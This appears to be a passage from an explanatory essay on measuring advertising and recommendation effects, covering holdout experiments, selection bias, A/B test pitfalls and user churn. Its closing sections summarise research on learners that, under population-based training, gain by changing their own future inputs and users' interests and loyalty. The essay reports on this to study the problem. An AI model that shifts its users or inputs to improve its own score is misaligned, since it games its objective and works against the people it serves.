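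Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, later analysed 432 experiments on Google's display network, with an average of 4 million users each. The median increase was 17% for site visits and 8% for conversions. At an 8% lift, about 93 of every 100 conversions would have happened without the ads. Advertisers who run experiments may not be typical, but a few lucky campaigns are unlikely to explain results from so many.

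### eBay's search ads

People see search ads just after typing in what they are looking for, so they may already be about to buy. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large experiments at eBay to measure what its search ads added.

They assigned places instead of people, using 210 media markets, regions of the United States that advertisers treat as units. eBay could stop its ads in some markets and keep buying them in others, and they compared how sales changed in the two groups. If sales fell by 3% where the ads stopped and by 2% where they continued, for example, stopping the ads would account for one percentage point of the fall. The other two would reflect the season or something else that affected the whole country.

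This comparison includes everyone in the assigned markets, even people who never searched for anything eBay advertised. Their purchases add noise to the sales figures, so an advertiser has to spend a great deal for the effect of its ads to be detectable.

The results depended on what people had searched for. Ads on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit, presumably because people could reach the site just as easily through the free link.

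On other searches, such as those for a type of product, the ads increased purchases by people who were new to eBay or used it infrequently, but did not influence frequent users. Because frequent users accounted for most of the cost, the ads lost money overall.

Ads can work on some people and still lose money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eBay pays 50 cents a click, and 90 of every 100 clicks come from frequent users who would have bought anyway. Those clicks cost $45 and add no sales. The other 10 clicks come from new users and cost $5. If they lead to two extra sales with a profit of $10 each, the ads bring in $20 but cost $50, a loss of $30. eBay would want to show the ads only to new users, if it could identify them before paying for the click.

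The measured returns were a fraction of non-experimental estimates, because people who intend to buy are also more likely to click. However, the experiments mainly measured short-term returns, so they may have missed the longer-term value of new customers who come back to buy again. eBay was also already well known, and a larger share of a little-known company's potential customers may resemble eBay's new users.

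### Fifteen experiments on Facebook

The eBay study covers one company. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) covers experiments by 15 advertisers on Facebook in the United States in 2015. The experiments ranged in size from about 2 million users to about 140 million.

Two of the four researchers worked at Facebook. The other two, who were from Northwestern University and had no financial interest in the company, chose the experiments. They required each experiment to have at least a million users and excluded retargeting campaigns. They didn't intend the sample to represent all advertising on Facebook.

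Facebook randomly assigned users in each advertiser's specified audience to a test group or a control group. Whenever the advertiser's ad won an auction for a control user, the system replaced it with the runner-up ad at the last moment, so the optimisation software treated the two groups alike. Because people log in to Facebook, the company could also keep each person in the same group on every device.

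To test whether the lottery had worked, the researchers compared the groups on age, gender and many other characteristics. Of the 1,251 comparisons, 4% had a p-value below 0.05, where about 5% would be expected from a fair lottery.

The researchers did not know which control users would have seen the ads, so they compared everyone assigned to the two groups and divided the difference in purchase rates by the share of the test group that the ads had reached. In one retailer's two-week campaign, 0.045% of the test group bought, compared with 0.033% of the control group. The ads had reached 37% of the test group, so they raised the purchase rate among the people they reached by about 0.033 percentage points, or 73% (95% confidence interval 49% to 103%). Comparing reached with unreached users would have given an estimate of 316%.

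Fourteen of the experiments measured purchases, and the increase was statistically significant at the 5% level in eight of them. The table gives the results per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the rates that Gordon and colleagues report. They multiplied all the purchase rates by an undisclosed number to protect the advertisers, so the counts are useful for comparing campaigns but aren't the true numbers of buyers.

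| Campaign | Buyers without the ads | Extra buyers | Lift | 95% interval for lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, e-commerce | 10 | 45 | 450% | 306% to 761% |
| B, retail | 46 | 33 | 73% | 49% to 103% |
| C, e-commerce | 42 | 26 | 62% | 43% to 86% |
| D, retail | 116 | 35 | 30% | 16% to 46% |
| E, e-commerce | 239 | 21 | 9% | 1% to 17% |
| F, e-commerce | 449 | 39 | 9% | 5% to 13% |
| G, retail | 1,436 | 34 | 2% | 0.4% to 5% |
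| H, retail | 6,325 | 78 | 1% | 0.2% to 2% |

The number of extra buyers varies much less across campaigns than the baseline does. People who saw campaign G's ads were about 19 times as likely to buy as people who saw campaign B's, yet the two campaigns added almost the same number of buyers per 100,000 people. A company would greatly prefer G if it judged them by conversion rate, but B if it used percentage lift. Campaign H has the smallest percentage lift but the largest estimated number of extra buyers, although its interval is so wide that the true number could be much lower.

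In the other six experiments, the estimated lifts ranged from −15% to about 3%, and none was significant at the 5% level. Some of those campaigns may still have worked. One interval ran from −35% to 20%, which is compatible with a harmful campaign or a very good one.

The median of all 14 lift estimates is between 2.4% and 2.7%. In a campaign with that lift, 97 or 98 of every 100 purchases by the people reached would have happened without the ads. In Campaign A, however, more than four-fifths of the purchases by people who saw the ads would not have happened otherwise, so a high conversion count can consist mostly of purchases that the ads caused.

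Five of the advertisers that measured purchases also measured registrations, such as signing up for an account. In all five, the estimated lift was larger for registrations than for purchases. Gordon and colleagues suggest that registering is easier to prompt because it is usually free, and that people may rarely find the registration page without the ad.

One financial company's ads increased visits to a particular page about sixteenfold among the people they reached, but the estimated increase in purchases was 1.3%, with an interval from −5% to 8%. A system trained to bring people to that page would cause many more visits, but the company might gain no sales.

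## How evaluations mistake selection for effect

Many companies judge their ads and recommendations without a holdout. They estimate what people would have done otherwise by looking at the same people on other days, at people the ad didn't reach, or at who clicked. Any of these comparisons can make a difference in baseline rates look like an effect of the ad.

### Busy days online

In a before-and-after comparison, a company compares how often people searched for its brand on the day they saw its ad with how often the same people searched for it on earlier days. Suppose each person goes online every other day, and 2% of those online on any day search for the brand. The ad can reach people only when they are online, so 2% of them search on the day they see it. They were offline for half of the earlier days, so their average over those days was 1%. Searches therefore appear to double, even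 if nobody noticed the ad.

Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2011) call this activity bias in *Here, There, and Everywhere*, and use three controlled experiments to show how far such comparisons can go wrong. In the first, people who saw an ad were much more likely to search for things related to the brand that day than their recent history would suggest, for reasons unrelated to the ad. The second found the same bias in page views across a wide range of websites.

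In the third experiment, Lewis, Rao and Reiley tracked people who opened accounts with a competitor of the advertiser. Many more did so on the day they saw the ad than on other days. An analyst without a control group might have concluded that the ad was sending customers to a rival, but the experiment showed that it had hardly any such effect. Companies that have no holdout can run a similar check by applying their usual method to something the ad is unlikely to influence, such as visits to an unrelated website. If the ad appears to increase those visits too, the increase probably reflects days when people are more active online.

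Days when people spend more time online than usual also distort comparisons between those who saw the ad and those who didn't. Comparing people with similar histories accounts for how much time they usually spend online, but not for the free evening last Thursday when someone both saw the ad and bought the shoes. Comparisons that span several months are also weaker because different people may be using the service by the end.

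### Adjusting for thousands of characteristics

A more careful analyst looks for people who missed the ad but otherwise resemble those who saw it. One common method estimates each person's chance of seeing the ad from their age, interests, past purchases and so on. Statisticians call this chance the propensity score. The analyst then compares people whose scores are similar. Here is an invented example with two groups of 10,000 people:

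| | 20% chance of seeing the ad | 80% chance of seeing the ad |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw it | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| People who didn't | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Purchase rate among those who saw it | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Purchase rate among those who didn't | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Across both groups, 2.8% of the people who saw the ad bought something, compared with 1.4% of those who didn't, so the ad seems to have doubled the purchase rate. Within each group the difference is only 0.2 percentage points. Most of the apparent effect came from the platform showing the ad mainly to people who buy more anyway.

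The figure of 0.2 points is correct only if chance alone decides which people within a group see the ad. Suppose some people in the right-hand column had started shopping for shoes that week, and the platform had detected this and shown them the ad. These shoppers would be more common among those who saw it, and the 0.2 points would include purchases they were going to make anyway. The analyst can't rule this out with the same data, because the records don't show who had started shopping.

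Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested how well such adjustments work on Facebook. They used 563 experiments that advertisers had started between November 2019 and March 2020. Some experiments tested several versions of a campaign, so there were 663 comparisons between a test group and a control group. The median comparison covered about 7.4 million users. The researchers first measured the effect of the ads by comparing the two groups. They then set the control group aside and tried to get the same result by comparing people in the test group who had seen the ads with those who hadn't.

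They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including age, number of friends, interests, recent activity on Facebook and purchases in the previous month. They also had Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to do what the advertiser wanted. Few advertisers could get comparable data.

Besides matching on propensity scores, the researchers tried double machine learning, which adds a second model that predicts who will buy. The method predicts what each person who saw the ad would have done without it, and subtracts that from what they actually did. It then checks its predictions against people who didn't see the ad, giving the most weight to those most similar to the people who did, and corrects for the average error. They trained each model on two-thirds of the users and applied it to the remaining third, so that a model couldn't do well by memorising its data.

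The table gives the median lift for 1,673 outcomes, since most advertisers measured more than one.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying or registering | 5% | 24% | 64% |

In roughly four-fifths of cases, adjusting with double machine learning came closer to the experiment's result than simply comparing people who had and hadn't seen the ads. But its median error for the final steps was still 57 percentage points, many times the typical effect.

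Advertisers can't correct for this by dividing every estimate by about five, because the errors vary too much from one campaign to the next. For one group of results on the final steps, the typical lift in the experiments was about 4%, while the middle half of the machine-learning estimates ranged from −62% to 41%.

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. When a user opens a page, they see a given ad only if it enters an auction and wins, and they scroll far enough. The outcome depends on details that change from one auction to the next, and platforms typically don't keep them all. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, with hundreds of data points in each. The researchers' data on users' interests and general activity dated from the Sunday before each experiment began, and the median experiment ran for 30 days. The data therefore couldn't show who spent more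 time online during the campaign, or who began to want the product halfway through.

Both methods made larger errors on retargeting campaigns than on campaigns aimed at new customers. They also did worse when many people would have bought without the ads. This makes sense because if nobody would buy without the ad, the baseline is zero for everyone and there is no selection to remove. Adjustment is therefore least reliable for the campaigns most likely to target people who would have bought anyway.

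According to the funding note in *Close Enough?*, Moakler works for Meta and owns shares in it, while Gordon and Zettelmeyer became part-time Facebook employees, working three hours a week, to get access to the data. A company that sells ads has little to gain from showing that common methods exaggerate what ads achieve, but the result does favour the kind of experiments Meta offers its advertisers.

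### Credit for clicks

Crediting an ad with the purchases that follow a click uses no comparison group. Many of those purchases might have happened anyway, as with eBay's ads on its own name. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, point out that counting clicks can also make an ad look less effective than it is, because it leaves out people who see the ad online, don't click and later buy in a shop.

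There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Credit can also go to the wrong ad. Lewis and colleagues describe evidence that banner ads lead people to search for the advertised brand. If those people then click on a search ad and buy, the search ad gets all the credit.

Recommendations raise the same question. Suppose an online shop's page for a tent recommends a camping stove, and 100 of the page's 1,000 daily visitors click on it. The recommendation probably doesn't cause all 100 of those visits, because people who want a tent often want a stove too, and some of them would have searched for one without the link.

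A sudden surge of visitors can help separate the two. Say a television programme features the tent, and visits to its page rise from 1,000 to 6,000 that day, while the number of people who go straight to the stove's page stays the same. Clicks on the recommendation rise from 100 to 300. The 5,000 extra visitors produced 200 extra clicks, a rate of 4%, and since overall demand for stoves did not rise, the recommendation probably caused them. If it works equally well on the tent's regular visitors, it causes about 40 of their 100 clicks, and the other 60 come from people who would have reached the stove anyway.

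Sharma, Hofman and Watts applied this reasoning to surges in traffic on Amazon and estimated that most clicks on its recommendations would have happened anyway. Their method requires no experiment, but it assumes that the extra visitors respond to recommendations much as regular visitors do. People who look up a tent because they saw it on television may only be curious. If regular visitors are more open to suggestions, recommendations cause more of their clicks than the estimate suggests.

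### Testing one ad against another

Advertising platforms also let companies compare two ads in an A/B test. The platform randomly divides users into two groups and makes a different ad available to each. It then optimises the delivery of each ad separately, as in the example of the shoe and turtle ads, so the test only resembles a randomised experiment.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, use the term "divergent delivery" for two ads in a test reaching different mixes of people. A difference in the ads' results may then come from the ads, the audiences or both. Randomly assigning users doesn't prevent this, because it determines only which ad they might see. The audiences differ even while the test is running, and the advertiser can't detect the difference. According to the paper's abstract, Braun and Schwartz demonstrated this in their own test on a major ad platform.

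Stone's *Market Researchers and Online Advertisers, Are A-B Tests Leading You Astray?* introduces the problem with a landscaping company that specialises in native plants and saving water. Suppose, with invented numbers, the company tests an ad about water against an ad about plants and counts how many people ask for a quote. Without any ad, 5% of keen gardeners and 1% of other people would ask. The water ad adds half a percentage point in both groups, and the plant ad adds a full point. The platform shows each ad to 10,000 people but sends the water ad mostly to gardeners.

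| | Water ad | Plant ad |
|---|---|---|
| Gardeners who see it | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Other people who see it | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| **Requests for a quote** | **470** | **280** |
| Requests they would have made anyway | 420 | 180 |
| Extra requests | 50 | 100 |

The water ad wins the test easily, although the plant ad has twice the effect on everyone. If each ad had gone to 5,000 gardeners and 5,000 other people, the plant ad would have won by 400 requests to 350.

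A holdout for each ad would have revealed the 50 and the 100. Even then, the company would need to compare the two effects carefully. If the plant ad had worked especially well on people who aren't gardeners, part of its advantage would have come from its audience.

A company can still use an ordinary A/B test to learn which ad gets more responses when a particular platform delivers it. But the test is a poor guide to which message people find more persuasive, and so to what the company should put on a billboard. In the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), Braun and Schwartz say their concern is that people present the results as if they came from balanced experiments and then make decisions on that basis. They don't object to the tests themselves.

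Academic researchers make this mistake too. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (2025), by Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, reviewed 133 published studies that used the platforms' testing tools. Researchers had wrongly presented most of the studies as randomised experiments and described most of the findings as causal. According to the Advertising Research Foundation, advertisers can reduce the imbalance by how they set up targeting, budgets, bids and placements.

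### Why companies skip experiments

Facebook doesn't charge advertisers extra to hold out a control group, but Gordon and colleagues observe that advertisers may face internal pressure to skip one so that a campaign reaches as many people as possible. A company that does use a control group may still learn little, because people's spending varies so much that it hides the effect of an ad.

In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) studied 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on ads. They used the 19 retail experiments to describe a typical two-week campaign, which costs 14 cents per person. Customers spend an average of $7 each during those two weeks, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of $75.

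The standard deviation is so large because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. If one person in 100 spent $700 and the rest spent nothing, the average would be $7 and the standard deviation about $70.

Suppose the retailer wants a 25% return on the cost of the ads, and half of what it charges for its goods is gross profit. The campaign then has to add 35 cents of sales per person, which brings in 17.5 cents of gross profit for every 14 cents spent. That is a 5% increase in sales, which most retailers would welcome. With N people in each group, the expected distance of the result from zero is:

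number of standard errors = √(N/2) × (0.35 / 75)

With a million people in each group, the expected result is 3.3 standard errors from zero, so the experiment will very probably detect the effect. With 100,000 people in each group, the expected result is 1.04 standard errors from zero, and Lewis and Rao calculate that the experiment would fail to detect the effect of this profitable campaign 74% of the time.

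If the smaller experiment finds a significant effect, it will overestimate its size. The standard error is about 34 cents, and an estimate must be at least 1.65 standard errors above zero to be significant in this test. Only estimates of 55 cents or more would be significant, although the true effect is 35 cents.

The retailer also wants to know whether the ads paid for themselves, which is harder to establish than whether they had any effect. The campaign breaks even if it adds 28 cents of sales per person, 7 cents less than the target. The number of people required rises with the square of the precision, so distinguishing a 25% return from breaking even takes 25 times as many people as distinguishing it from no effect, or 50 million instead of 2 million.

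*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that the median confidence interval for the return on investment in the 25 experiments was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a campaign that seemed to earn 10% might have lost 40% or earned 60%. Waiting longer to include delayed purchases tends to make the problem worse because, as Lewis and colleagues explain, the measured effect usually grows but the noise grows faster.

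Facebook's experiments have the same limits. For about three-quarters of the outcomes that Gordon and colleagues examined, the experiments had at least an even chance of detecting a 10% lift, but the median lift for purchases and other final steps was only 5%. Ads' effects on clicks and page views are easier to detect because they are larger, which helps explain why companies rely on these metrics so much. Lewis and Rao caution that their results don't necessarily apply to small firms and new products, which may also be easier to study.

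An advertiser who gives up on experiments for this reason is no better off with other methods. In the retail example, if the people who saw the ads would have spent just 5% more than the others even without them, a simple comparison would give an estimate twice the true effect. Collecting more data would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise suspicion of any non-experimental method claimed to be more precise than an experiment.

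Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show, for a product that earns $30 per sale. The ad breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. They calculate that if the ad reaches people whose baseline chance of buying is 10% higher, which they call a very modest degree of targeting, the effect of selection will be 600 times the effect of the ad. But the figure of 600 requires a difference of 10 percentage points, which is not modest. If people normally had a 1% chance of buying and the targeted ones had a 1.1% chance, the effect of selection would be six times the effect of the ad, which is still more than enough to make a worthless ad look very successful.

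### Learning from other campaigns' experiments

A platform can run experiments on some of its campaigns and use the results to predict the effects of the rest. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, tested this idea on 2,226 results from 998 Meta experiments, most of which measured several outcomes. They started with much the same collection of experiments as in their earlier study.

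For each result, they knew how many extra actions the ads had produced per dollar. They trained a model to predict this number from information that exists for any campaign, with or without a holdout. This information included the advertiser's settings, the share of the audience that saw the ads, the number of people who went on to act, and last-click credit, which counts the people who acted within a set time after clicking the ad. They then tested the model on results they had left out of training.

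Last-click credit is a biased measure of an ad's effect, but it can still be a good predictor of it. If past experiments show that about half of the credited bookings for travel campaigns would have happened anyway, a platform can roughly halve the credit for the next travel campaign. The model learns such corrections from many features at once. This doesn't require identifying the users who would have acted anyway, because the experiments measured how many there were in each past campaign.

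Gordon and colleagues scored the predictions by R², giving more weight to expensive campaigns. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as accurate as assigning every campaign the average effect, and negative for predictions worse than that.

| What the prediction uses | R² on results left out of training |
|---|---|
| Seven-day last-click credit, taken at face value | 0.19 |
| Campaign settings | 0.35 |
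| Settings and the number of people who acted | 0.46 |
| The same, plus seven-day last-click credit | 0.85 |
| All available information | 0.88 |

Most of the improvement came from last-click credit, even though that measure did badly on its own. It overstated the extra actions by a third on average, but campaigns with more credit per dollar usually had larger effects. The overstatement was about 20% in e-commerce, 50% in retail and 100% in travel. Without adjustment, last-click credit predicted the effects of e-commerce campaigns well, with an R² of 0.90, but its R² was below zero in retail and travel.

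These results come from a social network, where people usually arrive to see posts, not to shop. If someone clicks on an ad there and buys the product, the ad probably contributed to the purchase. A search ad is less likely to have done so, so Gordon and colleagues warn against assuming that last-click credit would predict the effects of search ads equally well.

The method also needs many experiments. The model's R² was 0.37 when it was trained on 50 experiments and 0.72 when it was trained on 400. For advertisers that hadn't appeared in the training data, R² was 0.72, compared with 0.87 for those that had. R² fell from 0.81 to 0.60 when the researchers used campaigns from 2019 to predict campaigns from 2020. All the experiments had started within four months, so the relationship between credit and effect may change quickly, although Christmas shopping could account for some of the drop.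 A platform would have to keep running new experiments to find out when its model was out of date.

The score of 0.88 may be slightly too high, because the number of people who acted in the test group is part of both the prediction and the measured effect. A chance rise in purchases would increase both. Gordon and colleagues couldn't separate the two with the data they had, but they think the problem is small because the median experiment had 7.4 million users.

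All three researchers have ties to companies that sell advertising. Moakler works in ads research at Meta. Gordon and Zettelmeyer used to work part-time for Facebook and now hold positions at Amazon alongside their university posts. They describe the paper as university work. Amazon already uses a version of the method in its advertising business, and Meta has independently developed a similar one.

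An advertiser may care less about the exact effect of a campaign than about whether it was worth its cost. Gordon and colleagues set various thresholds for success and checked how often each method led to a different verdict than the experiment did. Last-click credit led to a different verdict for 12% to 20% of campaigns, and the model's predictions did for 8% to 12%.

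## When the system changes who stays

The comparisons in the previous section are misleading because an ad or recommendation reaches people with high baseline rates. A system can cause the same error by driving away people with low rates.

Suppose a video service has 1,000 users. Half are heavy users, who click on 10 recommendations a week, and half are light users, who click on 2. The service redesigns its home page and 300 light users leave. Everyone who stays clicks as often as before.

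| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 500 | 500 |
| Light users | 500 | 200 |
| Total clicks per week | 6,000 | 5,400 |
| Clicks per user | 6 | 7.7 |

Clicks per user rise by 29% while total clicks fall by 10%, even though nobody's wants have changed. This is a user-base shift, a change in who uses the service. A company that watched only clicks per user might conclude that the new page had made people want its videos more.

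### Counting the people who left

Random assignment doesn't prevent this mistake if the analyst then counts only the users who stay. Say the service has 2,000 such users and randomly gives half of them the new page. At the end of the month, the remaining users average 7.7 clicks a week with the new page and 6 with the old one. The two groups started out alike, but the new-page group has since lost 300 light users.

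The remedy is to fix the list of people at the start, follow everyone on it, and count those who left as zero. For each group:

clicks per person assigned = share who stayed × clicks per person who stayed

Weekly clicks per person assigned are 0.7 × 7.71 = 5.4 with the new page and 1 × 6 = 6 with the old one. The new page reduces clicks by 0.6 per person, or 600 a week among 1,000 people, which matches the fall in the total. This is the intention-to-treat comparison again, with people who left in place of people the ad never reached.

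Some people would leave the old page too. If 100 light users did, the old-page group would make 5,800 clicks, or 5.8 per person assigned, and the new page would reduce clicks by 0.4 per person assigned. Dropping the people who left from both groups would still give the wrong answer, because the remaining 900 people in the old-page group would average 6.4 clicks and the remaining 700 in the new-page group would average 7.7.

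Someone who has left is correctly counted as zero, because the metric counts clicks on this service. But that zero doesn't measure what the person wants, and they may be watching the same videos elsewhere.

Jin and Ba (2021), in *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe the same problem in business software. A bad change that loses active users can raise revenue per user, because the people who remain are probably the most active. They advise testing the numerator and denominator of such a ratio separately. In the example, that would show clicks down by 10% and users down by 30%.

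The mix of users behind a metric can also shift without anyone leaving. Jin and Ba point out that a click-through rate averages users' own rates, giving more weight to people who view more pages. Suppose a site has equal numbers of heavy and light users. Each heavy user views 100 pages a week and clicks on 10, while each light user views 50 and clicks on 2, so the overall rate is 8%. If the light users view half as many pages but still click on the same share of them, the overall rate rises to 8.8%.

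*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar case, a large field experiment that removed personalised recommendations from an online platform. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content cut the number of posts they viewed by 23%, more than other users did. Their logins didn't fall more than other users', so they mostly spent less time on the platform instead of abandoning it. Any average taken over posts viewed would give these users less weight after the change. The people who left the platform were similar to those who stayed on the characteristics observed in the study, but the two groups may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

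Ratios can also make a good change look bad. If a change raises likes by 5% and video plays by 10%, likes per play fall even though both increased. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024) draws on 153 experiments from 2023 at the short-video platforms ShareChat and Moj. In those experiments, ratios such as clicks per showing or retained users per active user often gave a statistically significant result in the opposite direction to the platform's main long-term measure.

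If the service builds its fixed list from whoever visits during a short test, the list will miss many light users, as *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) explains. The service can avoid this by listing everyone who used it over a longer period before the test.

Counting users can reveal that something has gone wrong. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) recommends comparing the number of users observed in each group with the number expected from random assignment. In the example, the analyst would find 1,000 users in one group and 700 in the other, when chance would normally produce a gap of around √1,700, or 41. Lost data and faulty assignment can also cause such gaps, so the analyst still has to find the reason.

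### When a test ends too soon

Following every user gives the right answer only for the period of the test. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show how the answer can later reverse. In the model, new users arrive at a constant rate, and each user leaves in a given period with probability (1 − q)(1 − e), where q is the quality of their recommendations and e is a hidden trait that makes some people more inclined to stay. Quality might be measured as the share of recommendations the user clicks on.

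In Ma's simulation, a new algorithm raises quality from 25% to about 44% for users the old one served badly, and lowers it from 75% to about 70% for users it served well. With 1,000 new users per period, Ma's formulas give these results:

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, first period | New algorithm, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 62.5% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Users who leave per period | 1,000 | 969 | 1,000 |
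| Users | 7,111 | 7,111 at the start | 6,862 |

A test lasting one period would show better recommendations and fewer departures, but in the long run the service has fewer users and worse recommendations on average. Among the most loyal of the well-served users, the average stay falls from 16 periods to about 13.5, so their extra departures take a long time to add up. The gains among badly served users arrive sooner, which keeps the number of users above its old level until the seventh period.

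In Ma's model, a service can't permanently raise its average quality by driving people away, because once the model settles down, average quality is higher than before only if the number of users is higher too. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including that the number and mix of newcomers never change.

### Departures that feed on themselves

Newcomers may instead resemble the people already there. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, simulate a service with 1,000 users, 495 in Group 1 and 505 in Group 2. Group 2 is slightly more interested in what the service offers, so its members have a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation, compared with 40% for Group 1. Anyone who doesn't receive one leaves, and a newcomer takes their place. If Group 1 makes up 45% of users, a newcomer has a 45% chance of belonging to it.

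If everyone faces this choice once per round, Group 1 loses an average of 297 of its 495 members in the first round and gains about 272 newcomers, leaving it with about 470. Because its share is now smaller, it attracts fewer newcomers in the next round. Group 1 eventually shrinks to a small fraction of users, although the two groups were almost equal at the start. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar simulation in which one group ended up with 8.9% of the places.

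The service has 1,000 users throughout, so the problem doesn't show up in the user count. It might not show up in an ordinary holdout either, because newcomers respond to the whole user base, which the test and control groups share.

Departures also limit what the system can learn, since it gets no data from people it has driven away. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) showed that this can reinforce itself, because people who get inaccurate results leave and the system then gives their group even less weight. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) calls the result an overspecialization trap. It constructs a worst case in which a system makes no errors on the users it keeps but does arbitrarily badly on the population as a whole, even though a model that served everyone well was available. This case arises when people choose between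 services mainly out of prior preference.

People who leave may be better off elsewhere. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, modelled several services that each adapt to their current users while users move to whichever service suits them. In the stable outcome, each group settled on one service, and people were better served than in earlier models with a single service.

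Counting users who leave as zero corrects the measurement, but a system that maximises the corrected number may still drive people away. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user whom the service can't tell apart. Enthusiasts like 95% of the items in category A and 79% of those in category B. Other users like 10% of A and 81% of B. Everyone leaves at the first item they dislike.

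| Average likes before leaving | Always recommend A | Always recommend B |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 19 | 3.8 |
| Other users | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| **Everyone** | **9.55** | **4.01** |

When the service can't tell enthusiasts from other users, recommending only A gives the highest average across everyone who arrives. This drives away nine in ten non-enthusiasts at once, but the enthusiasts stay long enough to more than make up for the loss. If the service could tell the two types apart, it could recommend A to enthusiasts and B to everyone else, and the average would rise to 11.6.

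### One simulation with both kinds of change

In a real service, users' views and the user base may change at the same time. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), which analyses arguments about Brexit on Reddit, warns that models of how people's views will develop are misleading unless they account for who leaves. If users with moderate views lose interest and leave, the average view among those who remain becomes more extreme even if nobody has changed their mind.

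In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) modeled changes in who uses a service and changes in what a given user is interested in, both in one simulation. They tested whether the way a system is trained affects how much it changes its users, even when its goal stays the same. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change in the data an algorithm receives that the algorithm itself causes. For a recommender, that includes both kinds of change.

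They distinguish three things people might mean when they say a system has an incentive to drive users away. The incentive is *present* if driving users away would improve the system's score, for instance because some types of user are easier to predict than others. It is *revealed* if the training method would lead the system to learn this behaviour, given enough capacity and experience. Otherwise it is hidden. The incentive is *pursued* if the system behaves that way. A revealed incentive may go unpursued because the behaviour is too hard to learn, or because improving the predictions raises the score more.

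### A test with two numbers

Krueger and colleagues built a simple prediction problem to see which training methods reveal such incentives. In each round, a learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, y₁ will be exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easy to predict.

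Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an average loss of 1 on each number, or 2 per round. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for y₂ has an average loss of about 1.25 on y₂ and none on y₁. The second learner predicts y₂ less accurately, but its total loss is lower because it changes what it has to predict. Krueger and colleagues count this as failing the test.

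Ordinary training passes the test because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the error in the current round, which pushes the prediction for y₂ towards zero. A higher prediction brings a benefit only in the next round, and training doesn't link that benefit back to the prediction.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. If a learner happens to predict more than 0.5 for y₂, its later losses are lower, so the method is more likely to copy it. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, even though the loss function was the same as before.

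They found the same pattern in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the agent's score by half a point in the current round but lowers it by a full point in the next. The researchers wanted agents that considered only the current round and therefore defected. Ordinary training produced such agents, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated.

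The problem persisted even when the selection step looked at only one round at a time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already collecting the reward when the method compares scores. A different learning method, which didn't use a population, had a similar problem. It ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers chose the starting conditions to make this possible.

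The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes a sacrifice in one copy, the next learner there gets the benefit. The sacrifice no longer improves a learner's score relative to the others, so selection no longer favours it. Rotation reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

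### Recommending articles to simulated users

The recommendation simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty score, which determines how often its members visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. At every step:

1. The simulation draws one user at random, with more loyal types more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, sees the user's type, predicts which article they will click on and puts an article at the top of the page.
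3. The user clicks on an article at random, favouring those that interest their type. The top article doesn't affect this click.
4. The type's loyalty rises or falls by 0.03 times its interest in the top article. Its interest in that article then rises by 0.003, and the simulation rescales its interests so that their overall size stays constant.

The loyalty rule represents people coming back to a service that shows them things they like. The interest rule represents the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe claims they have seen before. In the simulation, therefore, interest doesn't distinguish what users believe from what they want.

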